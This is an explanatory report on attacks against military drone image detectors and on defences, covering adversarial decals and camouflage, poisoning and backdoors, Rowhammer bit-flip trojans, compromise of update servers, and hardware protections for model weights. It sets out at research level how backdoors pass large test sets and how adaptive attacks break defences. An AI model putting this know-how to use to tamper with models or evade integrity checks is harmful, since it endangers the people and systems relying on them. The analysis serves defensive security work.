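| SegFormer-B0 | Labels pixels | Yes | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Labels pixels | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| RetinaNet | Draws boxes | Yes | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| FCOS | Draws boxes | No | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | Draws boxes | No | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The decal did by far the most damage to DeepLabv3, although the researchers had not used that model's weights to design it. It did little to SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of a model whose weights they had used. It barely affected detectors that draw boxes, like the example army's, even when the attackers had the weights, in contrast to the large effects on YOLOv3. The decal had to suit several vehicles and look plausible, and the researchers tested it at angles of up to 70 degrees from vertical, while the 2021 patterns had to work only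 in one familiar place. The table does not show how much having the weights helped, because that would require attacking the same model with and without them.

An enemy may also have a good substitute for the army's detector before it captures one. Du and colleagues point out that it is realistic to assume white-box access when a detector is built from an open-source implementation. Russian developers are known to adapt open models. The army's own retraining would make its detector differ from the public version, and the enemy could only guess by how much.

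An enemy that has captured the army's detector can test patterns on it and reject those that fail before putting any on trucks. With only a substitute model, it cannot tell whether a pattern will work as well as the decal did on DeepLabv3 or as badly as it did on YOLOv8n until trucks carrying the pattern are under observation. Testing on the captured detector is probably more useful to the enemy than the gradient, and it applies equally to patterns designed without a computer.

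### Sheeting, paint and decoys

The sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia is a defence of this simpler kind. It breaks up or covers the tanks' outlines. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Meduza reports any measurement of its effect. The attack of 6 July does not show whether the sheeting works, because the drone hit a wall before it reached its target.

Ukraine could measure the effect if it has recovered a working model. Some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, according to Meduza. Investigators could photograph the tanks with and without the sheeting, from the angles at which drones typically approach, and run the pictures through the captured model.

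RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian military trucks painted with bold black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explains that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images the model learned from. He expects any one design to work only briefly, since Ukraine can retrain its models on pictures of striped trucks, after which Russia can change the paint. Photographs already show a second design with swirls. RFE/RL gives no figures on whether the stripes have saved any trucks.

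Ordinary clutter can mislead a drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. The drones of 2026 may perform better.

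Some laboratory results also favour simple methods. In the simulated city, a plain grey square hid 8.2% of vehicles from SegFormer-B0, against 12.7% for the optimised printable decal. Shrestha and colleagues also found that covering part of a roof can backfire. SegFormer-B0 often missed much of a box truck's featureless roof, and almost anything placed there, even the grey square, helped the model outline the truck.

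Nets, dummies and smoke can deceive human operators as well as models, which is a further advantage over optimised patterns, since a person easily notices a striped truck. Optimised patterns should therefore matter most when a drone chooses its target with nobody watching, or when an operator looks only at what the software has marked. The evidence so far suggests that simple camouflage and decoys matter more in war, although no one has published a field comparison.

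### Defences that the enemy can study

Adversarial training builds the attacker's calculation into the training of the model. For each training image, the algorithm looks for the change that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

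Madry and colleagues published influential results for adversarial training in 2018, using a standard collection of small photographs. A normally trained network labelled 95% of them correctly, but only about 4% under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 46% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87%. The attacker in these tests had the network's weights, so the 46% is relevant to a captured model. But the attacks made only tiny changes to each pixel, and a network that resists those may still fail when someone puts a bright panel on a truck. Woo and Lee therefore recommend that training for aerial detectors include patterns in physically realistic positions.

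A drone can also filter its images before the detector processes them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists several such methods. One, PatchZero, blanks out a suspicious region, and another looks for regions with unusual entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are. Blanking out a pattern on a truck's roof also removes part of the truck, so the detector may still miss the vehicle. Woo and Lee cite a benchmark in which how accurately a defence located patches did not reliably predict how well it worked. They also propose checking successive video frames, because a pattern that suppresses a detection in one frame may cause odd jumps over several.

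An attacker who knows about a filter can design a pattern to defeat it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. If the filter is $g$, the attacker maximises $\text{loss}(f(g(x+\delta)), y)$ instead of the original loss, to find a pattern that still works after filtering. Capture makes such attacks easier because a drone that filters its own images carries the filter.

Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet, which tried to detect and repair altered images. In 2018 they and Athalye examined nine new defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient hard to use, and they broke six of these completely and the other partly. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, although their inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

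A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, since the attack itself may be at fault. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two networks that differed mainly in their image-processing backbone. The quantity the attack was meant to reduce fell by 12% on one network but rose by 8% on the other. They traced the failure to the attack rather than to any resistance in the second network.

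Extra sensors also make the enemy's task harder. A pattern printed to fool a visible-light camera may not change how warm a truck looks to an infrared camera. The benefit depends on how the army combines the two cameras' results. If the drone reports a vehicle whenever either camera detects one, the enemy has to fool both, but the operator will see more false alarms. If both cameras have to agree, the enemy needs to fool only one.

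### Different models on different drones

The army could also divide its 400 drones between two different detectors instead of putting the same one on all of them. Suppose a pattern designed on a captured model hides a truck from that model on 40% of passes and from the other model on 10%. These figures are invented, but the gap is plausible for some pairs of models. If half the drones carry each model, the truck goes unreported on 25% of passes instead of 40%. If one drone of each type flies over the truck and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time, whereas two drones with the same model would tend to miss it together.

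The army would have to measure the gap before relying on it. DeepLabv3 and SegFormer-B0 have quite different designs, yet the decal made from one degraded the other even more. Models that learn from the same images may well share weaknesses, and Shrestha and colleagues had retrained ten of their eleven models on the same simulated city. A weaker second detector could also add more misses in everyday use than it prevented under attack, and each model would need its own full evaluation.

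Using two different models also protects the drones less once the enemy has captured both, although that should take longer if each model flies on only half the drones. The enemy can then average the loss over the models as well as over distance, angle and light. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a camouflage designed against several detectors at once. On a 1:18 scale car, it succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases against three groups of detectors, which included convolutional networks and transformers, the two main families of image model. The success rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

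## How can a deployed model be altered without its users noticing?

Tampering, unlike evasion, changes the detector itself. A change made before the army distributes a new version reaches all 400 drones. The enemy would gain most from a change that leaves the detector working normally until a particular vehicle comes into view.

An attacker can make such a change at five points between training and use.

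| Where the change happens | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Does the stored model still match its approved hash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or relabels examples | Influence over a source of data | Yes, because approval comes later |
| Model file | Replaces or edits the weights | Permission to write to the storage | No |
| Preprocessing and runtime | Changes how images reach the model or how it runs | Permission to change the software | Yes |
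| Update server | Sends out an altered model or altered software | Control of the server, and the signing key if drones check signatures | Not if the model was altered |
| Working memory | Changes weights or code while the model runs | Code on the same computer, or physical access | Yes, but the copy in memory differs |

Changing the training data is called poisoning. Suppose someone slips 200 pictures of trucks with an orange square on the roof into the army's training set, all labelled as empty road. Training adjusts the weights to fit every example, so the detector may learn to ignore trucks with orange squares while it learns to find other trucks. The army itself then tests, approves and signs the poisoned detector. Retraining in the field gives the enemy another opportunity, because the enemy decides how its own vehicles look in the new pictures, though not how they are labelled.

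Altering the preprocessing code can do as much damage as altering the weights. The toy classifier described earlier gave the image $(0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3)$ a score of 0.5, which means "vehicle". If altered code passes on the same four pixels in reverse order, the score becomes −1.3 and the classifier no longer reports a vehicle. The code could start reversing the pixels only after a certain date, and so pass every test run before then.

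### How a backdoor works

A backdoored model has to behave well on ordinary inputs and badly on triggered ones, so researchers measure the two separately. Let $\tau(x)$ be the image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ the correct answer and $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants:

$$A = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big], \qquad S = \Pr\big[f(\tau(x)) = y^*\big]$$

$A$ is the accuracy on normal images and $S$ is the trigger's success rate. The attacker wants $S$ close to 100% and $A$ almost unchanged. For the army's detector, the trigger could be the orange square and $y^*$ could be "no vehicle".

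The printed patterns in the previous section exploit errors that a model already makes, whereas a backdoor adds a new one. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, measured the difference on four image classifiers. They used a standard method to compute a single pattern to push any image towards a chosen label, and it succeeded for 29% to 56% of images on the unaltered models. After they changed one weight in each model, the triggers for their backdoors succeeded more than 99% of the time.

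A backdoor's trigger can be a disturbance inside the processor rather than a pattern in the image. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to such a disturbance, which they caused with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief change in voltage. The camera image stays clean, so a filter that checks it for suspicious patterns cannot detect the trigger. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a small microcontroller with simple image sets. The attacker has to plant the backdoor in advance and then be close enough to disturb the chip, so the method is poorly suited to attacking a drone in flight but better suited to an unattended ground sensor.

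### Why a large test set can miss a backdoor

Suppose the army tests its detector on 10,000 aerial images, and a fraction $q$ of them happen to contain the trigger. If the detector gives the attacker's wrong answer on a share $S$ of those, and the correct answer on the rest, the test will measure:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,A + q\,(1-S)$$

When no image contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and $S$ drops out of the formula, so the army gets the same result whether the trigger works every time or never.

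If an orange square of the right size appears by chance in one image in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 test images contains one. The army would need about three million images for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if a test image did contain the square, the missed truck would add only one error to the roughly 800 that a detector with 92% accuracy would already make on this test.

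Planting the backdoor may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but perhaps by too little to notice. Li and colleagues' models lost 0.06 percentage points on average, or 6 images in 10,000. By comparison, for a detector that is right 92% of the time, the number of correct answers typically varies by about 27 between random sets of 10,000 images.

An inspector who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with a handful of images, but guessing the trigger is practically impossible. A 10-by-10 grid in which each square is black or white allows about $10^{30}$ patterns, and triggers can also vary in colour, size and position.

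### Tampering through updates

A reported breach of the servers that distribute 1001, a Russian drone firmware, illustrates the update route, although 1001 is flight software, not a machine-learning model. It adapts Chinese-made DJI drones for war, for example by removing the manufacturer's flight limits. Service centres install it from laptops that receive updates from a remote server. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the developers announced that unidentified hackers had broken into the distribution servers, shown false messages on the laptops and then disabled the system.

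This account comes from the developers, and The Record reports no independent confirmation. The developers also said the hackers had not altered the firmware and the risk of malicious code was "extremely low", but they still advised operators to disconnect their terminals. They had an interest in reassuring users, and The Record does not report how they checked. Nobody claimed responsibility. Oleg Shakirov, an independent Russian security expert, thought the hackers had probably attacked the update server, and noted that operators need working terminals to load the firmware onto drones.

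*UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time*, a Euromaidan Press article relaying a Forbes report, describes what appears to be a separate incident. The IT Army of Ukraine, a hacker group, claimed to have broken into the update servers in February 2024 and caused "a significant malfunction". Forbes judged that the attack only slowed the updates for a time. It added that a similar attack could plant malware in 200,000 Russian drones, a figure that matches the number the developers claimed to have updated. Neither outlet reports that any drone received altered software.

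Both incidents, as described, affected availability. An attack on integrity through the same servers would be harder to notice, because the terminals would keep working. Firmware 1001 went through more than 40 versions in two years, so another update would be unlikely to surprise operators. If drones accept only updates signed with a key that the owner keeps off the server, an intruder on the server cannot forge updates, but could still interrupt them or resend an older signed version (rollback).

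### What happens when one bit changes

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each 0 or 1. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and 23 give a fraction called the mantissa:

$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\,\text{exponent} - 127} \times (1 + \text{mantissa})$$

Li and colleagues use the weight 0.75 as an example. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent bits are 01111110 (126 in decimal) and its mantissa is 0.5, so its value is $2^{-1} \times 1.5 = 0.75$. The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is.

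| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | About $2.6 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second mantissa bit | 0.875 |

A weight of $10^{38}$ overwhelms the rest of the network and ruins it. To create a backdoor, Li and colleagues used a much smaller change, from 0.75 to 1.5. In their attack, OneFlip, they choose a weight that connects a neuron near the end of the network to the score for one class. They then compute a trigger that raises this neuron's output from, say, 0.1 to 10. On an image with the trigger, the altered weight adds $10 \times 1.5 = 15$ to the class's score instead of 7.5. On an ordinary image, it adds 0.15 instead of 0.075, which rarely changes the label.

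The quantized models that small drones usually carry are less fragile. If an 8-bit integer stores 0.75 as 96 steps of 1/128, flipping one bit can change the weight by at most 1. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Breier and colleagues, who found 8-bit integers more resistant to a single fault than floating-point numbers. But *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes an attack, SoleFlip, that plants a backdoor in a quantized model by flipping one bit.

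### Experiments on real memory chips

Attackers can flip bits with software alone by exploiting a weakness called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows of cells and refresh the charges many times a second. A program that reads one row very rapidly can drain enough charge from cells in neighbouring rows to flip some of their bits before the next refresh. The program does not need permission to write to those rows.

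*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) claimed the first complete backdoor attack of this kind on real hardware. Four later experiments give a better idea of the attack's current reach. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) attacked a graphics card, and OneFlip (Li and colleagues) used desktop computers. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory chips. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) attacked a processor whose graphics unit shares the main memory.

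| Attack | Hardware | Access assumed | Accuracy on normal images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues | Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, error correction off | Attacker's code shares the card | ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.02% | No trigger |
| OneFlip, by Li and colleagues | Two Intel desktops, DDR3 and DDR4 memory | Code on the same machine, knowledge of the weights, 1,024 clean images | Fell by 0.06 points on average | 99.6% on average |
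| ROBBIN, by Roy and colleagues | Intel desktop, three DDR4 memory modules | Code on the same machine, knowledge of the weights, a map of the module's weak cells | ResNet-20 fell from about 90% to 85% | About 90% |
| BridgeHammer, by Wang and colleagues | Intel desktop with built-in graphics | As for ROBBIN, plus the ability to pause the model's program | Fell from 92.4% to 86.3% on average | 88.9% on average |

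GPUHammer sabotages a model, and users would probably notice quickly. The 0.02% accuracy is the worst result of 50 attempts, in which Lin and colleagues moved the model around in memory so that the weak cell fell on a different weight each time. Of the four weak cells they tried, two flipped the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight and ruined every model tested, while the other two flipped mantissa bits and did almost no harm. They found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

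Roy and colleagues argue that earlier results depend heavily on the memory chip used. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions differ even between chips of the same model. Hammering a row may also flip bits the attacker did not intend to change. On their three modules, the share of memory pages (blocks of 4,096 bytes) with weak cells was 7%, 37% and 61%. They ran OneFlip against a small classifier, ResNet-20, on all three. It worked well on the first module, made by SK Hynix, which also made the DDR4 memory in one of Li and colleagues' computers. On the third, the trigger succeeded only 66.7% of the time and normal accuracy fell to 64.2%. With a larger network, normal accuracy was as low as 52.5% on one module.

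Roy and colleagues tested a competitor's method with their own settings, but their explanation is convincing because one stray flip in an exponent can wreck a model. Their own attack maps the weak cells of the target's memory and then designs the backdoor around every bit that will flip, which makes it more consistent but less stealthy. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% means about 500 more errors in 10,000 images, which an ordinary accuracy test on the running model would reveal. The attack's 90% success rate also overstates what the flips achieve. Their trigger covered about a tenth of the image, and it already produced the attacker's label 49% of the time on an untouched ResNet-20 and 62% of the time on the quantized version.

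BridgeHammer targets the hardware most like a drone's, because the Jetson computers in Russian weapons also have a processor and graphics unit that share memory. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested the attack on a Jetson. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on a quantized VGG-16 and by 11 points on a 32-bit ResNet-50. The attacker must also be able to pause the model's program, which normally requires administrator rights or access to the user account running it. Someone with that access could often change the model's file directly.

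All four experiments attacked image classifiers, and a detector that draws boxes might respond differently. A bigger obstacle in the example army's case is that the enemy must run code on each drone, and capturing one does not give it control of the others. A map of the weak cells in the captured drone's memory would not match the other drones' memory either. Li and colleagues themselves consider the practical risk of OneFlip low. Poisoned data and a compromised update server are more plausible ways to reach the whole fleet. A bit-flip attack mainly suits an intruder who is already on a shared computer and wants to leave the stored file untouched.

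### How well each check detects tampering

A trustworthy hash check detects a substituted or edited model file, but it misses poisoning that occurred before approval, because the approved file was already poisoned. It also misses altered preprocessing unless the owner hashes the preprocessing code, runtime and settings along with the weights, which is easy to do. It does not detect changes made in memory.

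Checking the copy in memory closes part of this last gap. Wang and colleagues added a step that hashes the loaded weights just before the model starts work and stops it if the hash doesn't match. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for their smallest model and 206 milliseconds for one with 24 megabytes of weights. A drone that processes 25 images a second would get through about five in 206 milliseconds. Repeating the longer check every minute would use about 0.3% of the computer's time, but an attacker who changed the weights just after one check would have almost a minute before the next.

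Such a check covers only the weights. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters! Universal DNN Model Inference Depletion*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in the code that runs the model. They report that this evaded all known defences, which generally monitor the model itself. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes a newer version in which one flipped bit reverses a decision in the compiler, the software that prepares a language model to run. The wrong decision then applies to every later request.

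Error-correcting memory usually stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Nvidia recommends error correction against Rowhammer, and *GPUHammer* measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning tasks when it was on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has since produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as *GPUHammer*. With error correction on, its attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000, and each one crashed the card. The paper also shows that an attacker can use such errors to take control of the computer. Error correction still stops simpler attacks, and a burst of corrected errors is a warning that someone may be hammering the memory.

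Restarting the model loads clean weights from storage, so the army could remove this kind of change by restarting each drone's computer before a sortie. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading also destroys the evidence. An investigator who suspects a bit-flip attack therefore has to copy the memory before switching the computer off.

In a known-answer test, the device processes stored images and compares its outputs with recorded ones. This catches sabotage like GPUHammer's at once. It can also catch altered preprocessing, if the test images enter where the camera's images do. A dormant backdoor will usually pass if the test compares only labels. Comparing the exact scores is much stricter. In the OneFlip example, the altered weight changes one class's score by 0.075 even on an image without the trigger. The recorded scores have to come from the same hardware and software, or harmless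 rounding differences will cause false alarms. The test also can't detect poisoning that happened before the army recorded the answers, because those answers came from the poisoned model.

Backdoor scanners look for the hidden behaviour itself. One well-known scanner, Neural Cleanse, computes, for each possible label, the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the scanner flags a likely backdoor. Scanning is the only one of these checks that could expose poisoning before approval, but it may miss a trigger that is large or that never appears in the image. Hommes and colleagues built backdoors that evaded several existing detection methods. They could adapt such methods to find the backdoors, but only by making strong assumptions about the fault the attacker would use.

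A scan before deployment cannot find a backdoor that someone adds in memory afterwards, as Li and colleagues note about OneFlip. A scan of a freshly loaded copy will also miss it, because that copy does not contain the backdoor.

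## How well can a device protect the model it carries?

The drone examined in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no encryption, so investigators could read its files. A better-protected drone would have several defences, such as a locked debugging port and sensors that erase the encryption key when someone opens the case.

| Protection | What it guards | How the enemy may still reach the model | Main cost |
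|---|---|---|---|
| Locked debugging port | Working memory, against direct reading | Reading the storage drive instead | Harder repairs |
| Secure boot | The start-up sequence, against unapproved software | Moving the drive to another computer, or exploiting a flaw in approved software | Managing signing keys |
| Encrypted storage | Files on a drone that is switched off | Finding the key, or switching the drone on | A little speed |
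| Key held in hardware | The key, against copying | Letting the drone unlock its own model | Sometimes an extra chip |
| Protected execution area | Weights in use, against other software on the drone | Measuring the chip's signals, or querying the model | Speed and memory |
| Tamper sensors | The key, once someone opens the case | Attacks that leave the case closed | Weight, a battery and false alarms |

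### Ports and start-up

Engineers test a new circuit board through a debugging port, which lets them pause the processor and read its memory. If the port still works on a deployed drone, the enemy can use it to copy the decrypted model. Manufacturers can lock the port before delivery, often by permanently changing a fuse inside the chip. Some chips let a workshop unlock it again with a password. Each drone should have a different password, so that a leaked password can't unlock the ports on other drones.

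Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. The first stage sits in permanent memory inside the processor, where the enemy cannot rewrite it. It checks the program that loads the operating system, which in turn checks the operating system, and so on up to the detector. The enemy can put its own program on the drive but cannot sign it, so the drone will not run it. Won and colleagues had to restart the computer with their own software to copy a model from chilled memory, and secure boot would have blocked that.

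But secure boot does not hide files, so anyone can read a signed file by moving the drive to another computer. Old versions of the drone's software still have valid signatures, so unless the drone blocks rollback, the enemy can install a version with a known flaw and exploit that flaw.

### Where to keep the key

Encryption protects the data on a drive. A 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, far too many to guess, so an enemy will look for the key instead. A person can type a password when an office computer starts, but a drone often has to start by itself. The simplest design stores the key on the same drive, perhaps inside the program that loads the model. An enemy who copies the drive then has both the encrypted model and the key, so the encryption delays them only until they find the key.

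RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of security controls, recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. The key stays inside the processor or a security chip, which decrypts data on request but has no command for revealing the key. Many small computers can do this with TrustZone, a feature of ARM processors that runs trusted programs in a "secure world" separate from the ordinary operating system. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) lists key management and secure boot among TrustZone's uses.

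Even a perfectly hidden key may not protect the model, because a captured drone is still an authorised device. If the drone unlocks its model whenever it is switched on, the enemy can unlock the model the same way. The security chip can block decryption unless secure boot has loaded approved software, which keeps the enemy's own programs away from the model. But the enemy can still test the working drone with chosen images or measure it with a probe.

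Instead of storing the key on the drone, the army could have the ground crew load it into working memory before each sortie. The key would be lost if a crash cut the drone's power, but not if the drone landed with a charged battery. A time-limited key would give the enemy less time to exploit this. However, a brief power failure in flight would leave the drone without its detector. RAND also advises owners to store weights on secure servers, "not local devices", but this is impossible for a drone that has to work without a radio link.

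### Why a running model is exposed

A processor must have a weight's actual value to use it. The toy classifier described earlier multiplied its first weight, 2, by a brightness of 0.6. If memory held that weight in encrypted form, say as 173, an ordinary processor would multiply 173 by 0.6 and produce nonsense. The device must therefore decrypt the 173 back to 2 before the multiplication.

Microsoft therefore treats theft of stored files separately from theft at run time, when a compromised program may hold the decrypted weights. *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), argues that protection has to cover every form a model takes as the device stores, loads and converts it. It finds that existing defences give only partial protection and add substantial overhead. Homomorphic encryption avoids exposing the weights by calculating directly on encrypted numbers,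 but *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites surveys that found it far too slow for real-time use on small devices.

A more practical option is to decrypt the model only inside a protected execution area, which the ordinary operating system cannot read. These areas usually have little memory and no access to the graphics unit, which runs models much faster than the main processor. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on performance by running DeiT-Small, an image classifier, inside TrustZone, the protected area on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier. The Xavier is an older relative of the computers found in Russian drones.

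| How DeiT-Small ran | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics unit, unprotected | 97.29% | 1.02 s |
| Protected area, unmodified | 97.29% | 4.43 s |
| Protected area, faster arithmetic | 97.29% | 1.80 s |
| Protected area, faster arithmetic and compressed model | 96.48% | 1.08 s |

The faster arithmetic handles four numbers at once. The compression replaces each large table of weights with two thinner ones. A table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns needs $nm$ multiplications, while two tables of sizes $n \times h$ and $h \times m$ need only $h(n+m)$. With $n = m = 384$ and $h = 64$, this reduces the multiplications from 147,456 to 49,152. Combined with storing most weights in 4 bits, the compression shrank the model from 83 megabytes to 3.5. On ImageNet, a harder set of images, a similarly compressed model lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy.

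The compressed model in the protected area was nearly as fast as the graphics unit, but the comparison probably makes the protected area look better than it is. DeiT-Small needs roughly five billion multiplications per image, and the Xavier's graphics unit can do hundreds of billions a second, so a well-tuned program on that unit should take much less than 1.02 seconds. A drone that processes 25 images a second has only 0.04 seconds for each. An army would have to repeat the test with its own detector before concluding that full protection barely slows the model.

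The protection also has gaps. In the prototype, an ordinary program loads the weights into normal memory before sharing them with the protected area. An enemy who controls the operating system could copy them during this step unless the owner has encrypted them. Wilson and colleagues do not consider attacks that measure the chip's signals. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, warns that TrustZone does not protect the memory itself, so cooling the memory chips might expose the model even if other software on the drone cannot read it.

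Hiding a model's weights makes evasion harder but does not prevent it. Wilson and colleagues report that adversarial attacks on a larger classifier succeeded 99.4% of the time when the attacker had the weights and 60% without them.

### Disguising the weights

Several designs disguise the weights, then do the heavy arithmetic on the fast graphics unit. Suppose the true weights are 2 and −1. The protected area swaps them, multiplies the −1 by 5 and the 2 by 10, and sends −5 and 20 to the graphics unit. For an input of 3, the graphics unit returns −15 and 60. The protected area divides these by 5 and 10 and swaps them back to get the correct products, 6 and −3. In a real model, the protected area disguises whole columns of weights this way, and anyone watching the graphics unit sees only the disguised columns.

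Rescaling a column leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged. If the developer started from a public model, each column probably still resembles one in that model, and an attacker can match them, as the ArrowMatch attack did. A newer disguise, ArrowCloak, resisted ArrowMatch by mixing a shared hidden column into all the others, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it in August. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), published a month later, describes a systematic attack on this family of disguises and proposes two additions to stop it.

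*Amulet* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its disguised models took at most 4.8 times as long to run on a graphics unit as unprotected ones, and the paper offers a mathematical proof that the disguise leaks nothing about the original weights. If the proof holds for a real implementation, an enemy would learn little from watching the graphics unit. But attackers have broken other disguises quickly, so an army should not rely on a new one until outsiders have tried to break it. The matching attack would be especially relevant if the army had built its detector from a public model, although much of this research concerns language models.

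### Erasing the key

Tamper sensors detect someone opening the case, using a switch under the lid or a mesh of fine wires that breaks when cut or drilled. Bank card terminals use similar sensors. When a sensor is triggered, a circuit erases the key that decrypts the model. This takes far less time than erasing the model because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. If the drone is running, the circuit also has to clear the working memory, which holds the decrypted model.

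This would obstruct the electromagnetic attack described earlier, which needed a probe beside the chip, but it would not stop an enemy from showing pictures to the camera of an unopened drone. The sensors need their own battery to keep working after the main one runs out. Settings sensitive enough to detect a careful intruder may also cause the key to be erased after a hard landing. Mohammadi and colleagues note that attacks on a chip's signals are especially hard to detect and counter in devices with little tamper resistance or cost-sensitive designs.

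### Locks inside the network

Another approach is to design the model so that a stolen copy works badly without a secret. *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, EdgePro, which was designed to avoid encrypting the whole model. EdgePro randomly selects some neurons, typically 5% of each layer, as authorisation neurons. When an authorised device runs the model, it replaces these neurons' normal outputs with secret fixed numbers, called locking values, and multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor.

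In a simplified example, a detector reports a vehicle when $s = a_1 - 2a_2 + 0.2$ is positive, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the outputs of two neurons. For one image, $a_1$ is 0.6 and $a_2$ would normally be 0.9, so $s$ is $-1.0$ and the detector reports no vehicle. If $a_2$ is locked at 0.2, $s$ is 0.4 and the detector reports a vehicle.

Training makes the whole network depend on the secrets. Half the training images have correct labels, and the network learns them with the locking values in place. The other half have random wrong labels, and the network learns those with the locks released. Chen and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers, including these four:

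| Model and image set | Trained normally | EdgePro, authorised | EdgePro, unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 100.00% | 99.29% | 10.01% |
| ResNet-18, 10 kinds of object | 87.28% | 87.10% | 11.71% |
| VGG-19, 100 kinds of object | 73.77% | 70.52% | 1.00% |
| DenseNet-121, 200 kinds of object | 55.47% | 55.10% | 0.35% |

Without the secrets, the models did little better than guessing. The accuracy loss for authorised users is below 1% in the paper's abstract but averages 1.63% in its text. The results for all 12 models give a loss of about 0.7 percentage points. EdgePro slowed ResNet-18 by 18% but more than doubled VGG-19's running time. These measurements come from a powerful server rather than a small device.

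Chen and colleagues then tried three attacks. In fine-tuning, the attacker trains the stolen model a little further on correctly labelled images, which in this test were a tenth of the test set. On the two hardest image sets, fine-tuning recovered only about a quarter as much accuracy as it did against rival schemes. In pruning, the attacker removes neurons to try to disable the lock. Removing 60% of LeNet-5's neurons raised its unauthorised accuracy from 11% to as much as 62%, but the three larger models stayed below 23%.

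The reverse-engineering attack searched for the secrets by changing neurons one at a time. With a single authorisation neuron in LeNet-5, it took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes to succeed, sometimes by finding a different neuron that worked equally well. With two, it took over 13 hours when the attacker knew which layers to search, and ran out of time otherwise. The attacker knew the scale factors in all these trials. A real model would have many more authorisation neurons, so such a search looks impractical.

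An enemy with a working drone may not need to search for the locking values and scale factors, because the drone loads them into memory whenever it runs the model, and anyone who can read that memory can copy them. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the device's memory, but none of their three attacks reads the secrets directly from it. EdgePro reduces the amount of data that needs encryption, but it doesn't prevent the secrets from being copied while the model is running.

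A later paper, *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026), gives further reason for doubt. It tests a related lock that adds an extra answer, "reject", for anyone without the key. On handwritten digits, the locked model was right less than 1% of the time. Yan then replaced its final layer and trained it briefly on 50 labelled digits, and accuracy rose to 97.9%. A new network trained on the same 50 digits reached only 64.8%, so the lock had left most of what the model had learned intact. This is one unreviewed experiment on a very easy task, and EdgePro's scale factors affect every layer, so the same shortcut might not work against it. Still, an enemy who captured a vehicle detector would have no trouble labelling 50 images.

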